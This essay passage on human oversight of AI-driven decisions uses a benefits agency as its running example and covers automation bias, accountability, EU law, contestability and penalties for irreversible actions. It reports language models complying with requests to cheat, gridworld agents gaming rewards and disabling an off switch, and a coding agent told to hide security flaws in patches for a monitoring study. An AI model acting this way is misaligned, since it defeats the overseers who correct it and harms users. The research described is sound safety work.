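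These figures do not transfer directly to ordinary practice, since the product was simulated and often wrong. But the agency's official would have a harder job in one respect, because the radiologists could see the image, while much of the evidence about a schedule arrives only after the agency has sent the letters.

Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a similar failure to use good advice in a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those who could consult a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74%, a difference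 that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. An official could therefore make the agency's results worse by rejecting good schedules as well as by approving bad ones.

How well people catch an AI system's mistakes seems to depend a good deal on the conditions of the review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology. Expertise appears to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake,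 such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that suited their work.

An experienced caseworker would probably judge a plan better than a laboratory volunteer would, but nobody seems to have measured how well anyone judges the best-scoring plan out of a million.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Police in London, for instance, judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms'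 recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Explanations of an algorithm's recommendations may not help either, because in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so. The court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough by relying on judges' discretion.

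He argues that if officials have to override an algorithm often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This is good advice about hardship, because the agency could add hardship to the algorithm's objective instead of hoping that an official will notice it in each schedule. The argument is weaker when harmful plans are rare, because even if a system is right in 999 months out of 1,000, a check could still be justified for the remaining one. He also acknowledges one evaluation in which staff who screened reports of child abuse overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

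His alternative is institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
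| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly the algorithm | People, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit | People alone |

Green proposes that an agency planning to combine people with an algorithm first test the combination, starting with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went live. If harm followed, the agency's leaders would have to explain why they adopted the system, and an official could not be the only person answering for the harm. Green has no trial showing that the proposal prevents harm.

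### The nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains how an official could end up answering for a failure alone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error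 in a headline. The presidential commission described wider problems, but it too wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

The operators did make the accident worse, as Elish accepts. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. Like the operators, an official who sees a schedule's forecast recovery, but nothing about hardship, lacks important information.

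Adding an approval step could make an official easier to blame without giving her much more control. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. But blame does not always fall on the operator. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way to detect the fault, and the blame went to the manufacturer.

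### Asking for a result without naming the method

Approval might still change what people are willing to ask a machine to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people to report die rolls. Each participant had ten rolls and earned as many cents for each as the number reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a 6 every time would earn 60.

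Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine following explicit rules | about 75% |
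| By a machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a machine given a goal | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the pattern was almost the same. Köbis and colleagues had to classify honesty differently for each kind of instruction, but the main findings held when they compared the reported rolls instead. The researchers suggest that people lose some self-respect when they cheat, and that a vague instruction lets them avoid that loss because they never have to state what they want done.

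The agency's staff told their system to maximize the money recovered and left the schedule open. A manager who would never write "hold the payments of people who are too ill to object" can still ask for the highest recovery and leave the method to the search. The experiments do not show that the staff secretly wanted those payments held. Anyone who turned the dial to maximum profit could guess what the machine would do with a die roll, but the staff may have had no idea what the March schedule would contain.

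Approval could restore some of the discomfort if the official had to sign a plain description of what the schedule does to people. The experiments did not test this, and signing a harmful plan may feel less like wrongdoing than writing one. A quarter of the people who had to write explicit rules still cheated.

An approver can also refuse, which matters because a machine might comply. In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and Köbis and colleagues gave the requests for full cheating to four language models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents refused much more often, even though they were paid to comply. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance the most. All four models are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may behave differently.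 But a caseworker who had to send each letter could decline to, and automating the letters removes that chance to refuse unless the agency provides another.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

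- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using such a system must give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review explains that an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone uses from 2 August 2026.

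These duties cover competence and the power to refuse fairly well, but Article 14 does not require anyone to show the overseer the plans the system rejected. Overseers who are aware of automation bias may also still be swayed by it, and Green cites research in which training reduced the bias without eliminating it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that defining a clear standard for "effective" oversight remains difficult. If the agency's system counted as high-risk, an official could have all the powers in Article 14 and still approve the March schedule.

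### Where approval has a better chance

Human approval is most promising when decisions are few, slow and consequential. The agency chooses only twelve schedules a year, so it could give two experienced caseworkers several days to review each one. It could not do this for an agent that takes thousands of steps a day. Practitioners quoted in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* would save human attention for decisions that are unfamiliar, high-impact or hard to reverse. This is professional opinion, not a test result, but it fits the evidence that people make fewer corrections when correcting takes more effort.

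Before seeing the system's choice, the caseworkers could write down what they would do that month. Green reports that making people decide first can improve their use of algorithmic advice. The system could then show them its best-scoring schedule beside a few deliberately different ones, such as the best one with fewer than 500 holds, the best one that holds no payments to people who have missed a letter, and last month's. If they signed one, they could tell a court why they preferred it to the others.

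Refusing the top-scoring plan usually loses less value than the scores suggest. In the earlier example, where true values vary as much as the errors and there are no freak plans, the best of a million plans scores about 6.9 and the hundredth about 5.3. Their expected true values are 3.4 and 2.6, so caseworkers who chose the hundredth would give up only 0.8, half the 1.6 gap in scores. They would also need a safe default, such as the agency's ordinary practice, because their managers would press them to sign if a refusal stopped all recovery for the month.

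The agency would still have to check that the caseworkers were actually reviewing the schedules. One manager quoted by ITPro says people who approve 99% of an AI system's proposals are probably acting as a rubber stamp. That test could mislead the agency, because if one schedule in 1,000 is harmful, perfect reviewers would approve 99.9%. They would see a harmful one about once in 83 years. The agency would do better to slip in schedules it knows are harmful, withdraw them before any letters go out, and count how many the caseworkers refuse. If they refused 18 out of 20, the agency would have some evidence for a 90% success rate. However, it could plant only the kinds of harm somebody had already thought of, and a wide search can find others.

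## How can people contest a decision that came out of a search?

If the caseworkers approve a harmful schedule, the claimants whose payments stop will probably be the first to notice. Whether they can contest the decision depends on who has to review it and how much of it that person has the power to change.

### What one claimant could challenge

Suppose Marta is one of the 300 people whose payments the agency held in March. She was in hospital and could not claim the money back, and she is now behind on her rent. She could object to four things.

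| What she challenges | Her complaint | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The agency's records show that she ignored a letter in January, but it went to her old address | Her record |
| The rule | The agency must give 14 days' notice of a hold, and she got ten | The hold on her payment |
| The objective | The system counts money recovered and ignores hardship | The score of every schedule |
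| The choice of plan | Another schedule would have recovered nearly as much without touching her payment | The schedule for the whole month |

In an ordinary appeal, people can contest only the facts and whether the agency followed the rule. An appeal officer can check an address or count days, and can release one payment without affecting anyone else's. But the officer cannot change the objective and has probably never seen the other 999,999 schedules. If the agency had Marta's address right and gave her 14 days' notice, she loses her appeal, even though she was too ill to respond.

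If a recipient asks why the agency held her payment, it can describe how the system chose the schedule. The system drew the March schedule at random from those scoring in the top 1%. If the system always took the top scorer, the agency could say that the schedule scored highest. Either answer explains how the schedule was chosen but doesn't justify it, because the agency could give the same answer whatever objective it had set. Even if it had told the system to cause as much hardship as possible, it could still say that the schedule scored highest or was drawn from the top 1%.

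To justify the hold, the agency would have to defend the objective and show that the score was accurate enough to rank this schedule above the alternatives. A top score is good evidence that a schedule is better than a typical one, but poor evidence that it is better than the runner-up. In the earlier example where true values vary as much as the errors, the best of a million plans outscores the runner-up by only about 0.28 standard deviations of the error. If the errors are independent, the runner-up is really the better plan about 44% of the time.

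### What European law lets her ask

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's benefit would almost certainly qualify. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented.

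The EU's highest court read Article 22 broadly in the SCHUFA case (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, assessed her negatively. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its clients made the actual decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, OQ could not have got a proper explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

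The agency therefore might not avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each schedule. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, but a court could apply the same reasoning to an official who follows the system almost every time. A high approval rate alone would not prove that the official approved the schedules without properly considering them.

Marta would also have a right to contest the hold. Article 22 states this right only for decisions based on a contract or consent, but a public agency would normally rely on a law. The court held that such a law must also let people obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. But these rights don't include a standard for judging whether a hold is wrong. If the facts are correct and the agency followed its rules, the human reviewer could confirm the hold in minutes.

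A second ruling, on the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, deals with what people need to know to contest a decision. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the company's automated assessment, although her credit score was good. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

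This would help Marta most if the agency had made a factual error. The agency might have to tell her that it would have left her payment alone if she had answered the January letter, and she could reply that she never received it. If the "procedure and principles" include the objective, she would also learn that hardship did not count. She would still have no right to make the agency change the objective, and the ruling concerns her own data rather than the plans that a search rejected.

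The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, expects it to make automated decisions easier. National governments seem to have resisted. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that their draft compromise no longer appeared to include the change. The governments agreed a position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, and a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists no change to Article 22. Negotiations begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance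 but raise privacy concerns*, so the existing article still applies.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision, so the official's signature would not remove the right. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

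Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the rules for high-risk systems of this type now start on 2 December 2027, so the right in Article 86 probably has little practical force before then. The article also does not require the agency to reconsider anything.

Britain has already moved in the direction the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions, and keeps tighter limits mainly for those based on sensitive data, such as health records. If no human was meaningfully involved in a significant decision, the organisation must tell the people affected about it and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A hurried signature should not count as meaningful involvement, but organisations and claimants will probably disagree about what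 does.

### Secret scores in Houston and Idaho

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. But the Constitution bars the government from taking a person's property or liberty without due process, and courts treat many public jobs and benefits as property for this purpose.

Houston's school district scored teachers with a statistical model of their pupils' test results and could dismiss those with low scores. The software company SAS kept the model's workings secret, and the teachers' union sued. In 2017 a federal court allowed the due-process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The judge wrote that when a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy of using it, and he did not order SAS to reveal its method. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss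 teachers over scores they could not verify.

The court rejected the teachers' broader argument that the model was too poor a measure to use at all, because on that point the Constitution requires only that the government's policy be rational. The teachers could insist on correct scores but could not make the district choose a better measure.

The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's scores. Similarly, correcting Marta's address in the agency's search might change which schedule scores best, and therefore whose payments the agency holds.

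Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 a federal court found that the formula rested on unreliable data and that the state's notices and appeals were inadequate. The court required the state to test the formula regularly and to provide a workable appeal, with help for people who could not appeal on their own. This went further than correcting individual budgets, because the state had to repair the formula. But both sides accepted that a care budget should match a person's needs, so the court did not have to decide what the formula's objective should be.

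### Planning for challenges

In 2019 the legal scholar Marco Almada argued that a right to human intervention means little unless engineers build systems that people can challenge. In 2022 Kars Alfrink and three co-authors developed this idea, called contestability by design, into a framework. They want systems to remain open to human intervention from early design through everyday use. Their framework includes explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outsiders to examine the system.

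At the agency, this would mean keeping all million schedules with their scores, recording the random draw, and making it possible to rerun the search with a corrected record or a different objective. Claimants' groups could also comment on the objective before the agency adopted it, when it would be easiest to change.

In 2021, the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban classified systems of contestation by whether the law sets out a detailed procedure or leaves it open, and by whether it gives people a substantive right to argue from or only a process. Article 22 leaves the procedure largely open and does not define a wrong decision. American law on credit-card billing errors, by contrast, defines an error, gives the cardholder 60 days to report one, and gives the card company at most 90 days to resolve it.

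A similar law for the agency could define a wrongful hold as one that leaves a claimant unable to pay rent. Marta could then win an ordinary appeal on grounds of hardship, even though the objective still ignored it. Her complaint would be about a rule, which an appeal officer can decide, rather than about the objective.

### People who never dealt with the agent

Marta at least knows which agency stopped her payment. An AI agent can also affect people who never used it, for example by cancelling another traveller's booking or editing a colleague's file. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined how clearly 63 public documents described the means of answering for such actions. The documents, all from 2020 or later, were 46 research papers and 17 other items, mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Each had to describe a system that does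 more than produce a single text reply, and reveal at least one mechanism through which the system acts. One researcher coded each document.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts with | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A pause before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 22 |
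| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The only document with a clear route to challenge was the framework by Alfrink and his co-authors, which is about contestable AI in general. Thirty documents clearly recognised effects on third parties, but Shi and DiFranzo report that these rarely described notifying the people affected or giving them a way to identify the action and contest it. They do not say how many did.

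The selection rule explains part of the contrast. Documents qualified only if they revealed how a system acts, so most would naturally be clear about tools, and there is little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper about a coding test. The 17 other items showed the same pattern, but they are few. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, and no second coder checked the results. They also stress that they measured what documents reveal, not what companies do. A company may have an excellent complaints desk that none of these documents mentions, although it would be little use to a traveller whose booking has disappeared if they could not find it.

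One proposal is to give each consequential action an identifier that an affected person could quote without seeing the full log, which might contain other people's data. The organisation would name who reviews challenges and keep the evidence long enough for people to discover the harm. This works only if the identifier can be traced to someone responsible for the action. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh could read everything the agent had published about him, but he did not know whose agent it was.

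### What the rejected plans could show

A search can leave a scored list of what the agency could have done instead, which a human official rarely has. Marta could ask for the best schedule that left her payment alone. If the system always chose the top scorer, the gap between the two schedules' forecasts would be the agency's estimate of what sparing her would cost. If that gap were $200 out of a forecast $2 million, a tribunal could doubt that the agency needed her rent money without understanding the forecasting model. In March, the system drew at random from the top 1% of schedules, so the best schedule that spared her could even have scored higher than the one it chose.

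But the $200 is far smaller than the likely error in either forecast, and like the objective, it leaves out hardship. The alternative schedule may hold a neighbour's payment instead of Marta's. All 300 claimants could also receive the same $200 figure, yet sparing all of them together could cost much more than $60,000, because the system could no longer replace each hold with an equally profitable one.

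A list of the best-scoring rejected plans would probably tell her less, because they would tend to share the winner's faults, as the top hundred that the official read did. If most of them also held her payment, the hold would look unavoidable. The list would also leave out any schedule the system never generated. If the agency chose which alternatives to show, it could pick ones that made the winner look good.

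The tribunal could learn more by having the agency add a penalty to the objective for each hold on someone who has missed a letter, then rescore the same million schedules. If the new best-scoring schedule recovered 98% of the money and held none of those payments, the agency would have to explain why it chose the last 2% over avoiding those holds. This comparison would let people contest the objective, although the tribunal would need a legal basis for ordering it.

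Baum and colleagues point out that researchers who propose particular types of explanation, such as accounts of what would have produced a different result, have not shown whether these meet the needs that lead people to ask for explanations. Knowing that she should answer the agency's letters helps Marta if she wants to avoid another hold in April, but not if she wants to show that the March hold was wrong.

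### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Agencies often resist giving explanations because people, such as the fraud ring in the earlier example, could use them to avoid checks. But a fraudster would learn little from the objective, though a lot from the exact threshold for checking a claim. An explanation of Marta's hold also becomes less useful to fraudsters once the March schedule has ended, especially if a random draw decides the next one. A feature that people could easily fake once they knew about it was probably a weak reason for stopping anyone's payment.

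European and American courts have dealt with trade secrets differently. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims secrecy must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person affected may see. A national law cannot automatically exclude access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Houston judge would have left the secret intact but stopped the district from relying on it. The Houston approach gives public bodies a strong reason to buy systems they can explain. Under the European approach, an agency might keep using a secret model, and Marta would depend on a judge or regulator who could understand it.

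Staff time is a more serious difficulty when many people appeal. At two hours each, appeals from all 300 claimants would take 600 hours, or more than a third of a caseworker's year. If a schedule affected 100,000 people and 5% of them appealed, the agency would need about six full-time caseworkers for a year. American courts weigh this kind of burden against what the person could lose and how many mistakes the extra procedure would prevent. When hundreds of people raise the same flaw, correcting it and rerunning the search should take much less work than hearing each appeal separately.

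The Council's position on the GDPR would also let organisations treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can prove an abusive intention. Lewis Silkin gives the example of a person who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Three hundred claimants who each made one request would not fit that description.

### When nobody loses enough to appeal

Suppose another schedule delays payments to 200,000 people by a few days, costing each of them $5 in bank charges. Their losses add up to $1 million, but few people would spend an afternoon appealing over $5. If 1% of them appealed and all won, the agency would repay $10,000 of the $1 million.

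Appeals can also make the search worse. If the agency counts only the money it keeps after appeals, the forecasting model will learn that holding payments to people who appeal saves less money. The search will then favour holds on people who seldom appeal, including those who are ill or have trouble reading official letters. This could happen even if the appeal officers decided every case correctly. A heavier penalty for each overturned hold would strengthen the effect. The agency would do better to investigate a random sample of holds that nobody contested and use the results to estimate how often its holds are wrong.

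A union backed the Houston case, and the Idaho case was a class action. A group can pay for an expert and compare how the system treated many people, and challenging the system's objective takes this kind of evidence. In the EU, data protection authorities can investigate without waiting for a victim to complain, and under the CJEU's reading of Article 22, automated decisions that breach it are unlawful even if nobody complains.

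The people affected also have to find out that there are others like them. Marta knows about her own payment, and perhaps a neighbour's. Unless the agency publishes figures on whose payments it holds, or lets an outsider examine them, each of the 300 may assume that the agency made a mistake only in their case.

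## What would it take to undo a machine's decision?

The agency holds Marta's payment in March, and her landlord evicts her in May. In June she wins her appeal, and the agency releases the payment. An official can reverse the decision in a minute by cancelling the hold. Reversing its effects would mean putting Marta where she would have been without the hold, in her old flat with no arrears. If another tenant has moved in, the agency can only compensate her, for example with money or help finding a new home.

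Whether harm can be undone matters more when nobody can fairly be blamed for it, because officials then have no threat of blame to make them careful and claimants have to rely more on repair. Repair can also deter, as long as the agency pays for it. Suppose each hold brings in $200, and one in 20 leads to an eviction that costs $8,000 to put right. The expected repair bill is $400 per hold, so an agency that counted it would stop making these holds, whoever was at fault. But a harm that cannot be repaired produces no repair bill, so a search that subtracted only repair bills would subtract nothing for the worst harms.

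### Paying for the chance to stop

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why a reversible plan can be worth more than a permanent one, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. They were writing about the development of natural areas, which people often cannot restore. Information that arrives later is useful only if people can still change the plan, and the extra value of being able to change it is called quasi-option value.

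Suppose the agency considers closing its local offices and selling the buildings. This gains $10 million with probability 0.6 and loses $10 million with probability 0.4. It could instead close the offices for a trial period and keep the buildings, which costs $1 million more but lets it reopen them if the plan is failing. In millions, the two versions are worth

permanent: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

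stoppable: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

If the score ignores anything learned later, the stoppable version counts as the same plan with an extra cost. It scores 1, so the machine picks the permanent version. A search that scores a million plans this way will rank every permanent plan above its stoppable version. To avoid this, the agency would have to score "try it, then decide" as a separate plan.

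The figure of 5 assumes that the trial does no damage and always reveals a bad plan. If it reveals a bad plan with probability p and never rejects a good one, the stoppable version is worth 1 + 4p, which is more than 2 whenever p is above a quarter. Even a fairly unreliable trial is therefore worth running, unless it ends before the harm appears. The optimizer's curse strengthens the case for the stoppable version. If the forecast was too optimistic and the real chance of success is only 0.5, the permanent plan is worth nothing, while the stoppable one is still worth 4.

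### Charging a plan for what it closes off

The agency can calculate quasi-option value only if it knows roughly what it might learn. Some researchers instead penalise any loss of future possibilities, without asking which ones people will want. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how easily a system can get from state x to state y:

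R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γ^N

Here N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is 1 or slightly less. If γ is 1, R is simply the best chance of ever getting there. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

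The system maximises its reward minus β times the penalty. If doing nothing would leave ten states reachable and an action makes three of them permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.3. A simpler rule, based only on whether the system can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues tested several versions in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the system took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would have been irreversible. In another room, the system earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the system had never acted, some versions saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

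Relative reachability did well in both rooms once it compared each action with doing nothing at that moment and included the delayed effects. It also did well in a third room, where the system had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each room, using a measure of true performance that the system could not see. The agency has no such measure. The exact method is also impractical outside very small worlds, because it compares every pair of states.

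Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system a set of auxiliary goals and estimates Qᵢ, how well it could still pursue goal i after a given action:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Suppose the system could score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals if it did nothing. An action that cuts one of those scores to 4 has a penalty of 6/20, or 0.3, before multiplying by λ. The goals can be random, because an action that greatly changes the system's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals probably also affects its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. In the experiments, five random goals were enough.

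The table shows whether a system got the best result in each of five gridworlds. Turner and colleagues tested the original version of relative reachability, which used the world without the system as its baseline.

| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability, original version | Attainable utility, no look-ahead | Attainable utility, with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't push a crate into a corner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
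| Don't bump into a person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don't disable the off switch | No | No | No | Yes |
| Save a vase and leave it safe | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Don't block a pallet on its way to someone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalises only losses, and a system that avoids being switched off loses nothing. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, but it failed without look-ahead because the shutdown came two steps later. For a goal of staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have given 250. The version that passed looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model of its world. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same design choices.

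Penalising gains can discourage improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) goes back to penalising only negative changes, the choice that left the off switch unprotected in the earlier tests.

Doing nothing may also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car would carry no penalty. If the agency's payments stopped automatically unless the system renewed them, letting Marta's lapse would also carry no penalty.

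*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that these methods protect the agent's own future options. Marta's eviction barely affects what the agency's system can do next month. The penalty would register the eviction only if the system's model of the world included her home, and even then it would measure the system's loss rather than hers.

### From gridworlds to language models

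The attainable utility formula has since reached language-model agents, in a changed form. In Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, weaker models score each proposed action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and their scores for a cautious default. After each action, the system learns whether it did harm and adjusts the weight of the penalty:

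new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target rate)

In the main experiment, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Always choosing the most basic patch solved 12.0% of the problems and let through no security flaws. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0%, but 55.0% of the chosen patches had security flaws. With a 5% target for flaws, the method solved 14.3% of the problems and let through flaws at a rate of 5.0%.

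At that target, and with the experiment's η of 0.3, one flawed patch raises λ by 0.285 and each safe one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe patches offset one flawed one. The method holds harm at a chosen rate, which helps little if a single failure is permanent. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The penalty also no longer measures reversibility, since a strange but easily removed patch can score very differently from the default.

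Another group of methods tries to learn from experience which steps are one-way. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, describe an estimator that Grinsztajn and co-authors introduced in 2021. It takes two states from records of the system's behaviour and estimates how often one comes after the other. A result near 1 suggests a one-way step, because the order hardly ever reverses, while 0.5 suggests that the system moves freely between them. Sorstkins and colleagues list four weaknesses:

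- The estimate depends on what the system happened to do during training.
- It uses a fixed time window, so if Marta needs 18 months to find a new flat and the window is a year, her recovery looks impossible.
- One threshold decides which actions are too risky everywhere.
- The method cannot undo a step once the system has taken it.

The researchers' version estimates Φ, the chance of returning to a state within K steps, and subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward. If a step turns out much worse than expected, the system goes back to where it was. In a standard exercise where an agent walks beside a cliff, the method cut falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In another, with a simulated taxi, it cut illegal actions by at least 99.9%. However, the researchers found that most of the benefit came from going back, which is easy to arrange in a simulation. The results therefore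 provide little evidence about settings where the agent can't go back after a fall.

A system can at least use a learned estimate to decide when to involve someone. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when an agent is in a state it probably cannot leave, so that a person can step in.

### Rolling back a software agent

Software agents can sometimes undo their actions outside a simulation too, because they often work with files and databases that keep earlier versions. Several recent systems borrow the idea of a transaction from databases. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), an agent's work takes effect only if it meets the conditions of the task, and otherwise the system rolls it back or compensates for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) keeps a log, pairs actions with ones that undo them, and runs the undoing actions in reverse order if the task fails. For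 example, if an agent created a folder and then put a file in it, the file must be removed before the folder.

Going back is most useful if the agent keeps a record of what went wrong, just as stopping the trial of the office closures is worthwhile if people learned something from it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's working context and its environment, but keeps information from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) likewise returns the agent to an earlier state with a lesson about the failure.

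*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always roll back an agent's own context, but can only partly roll back the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent can already put it back without another person's help.
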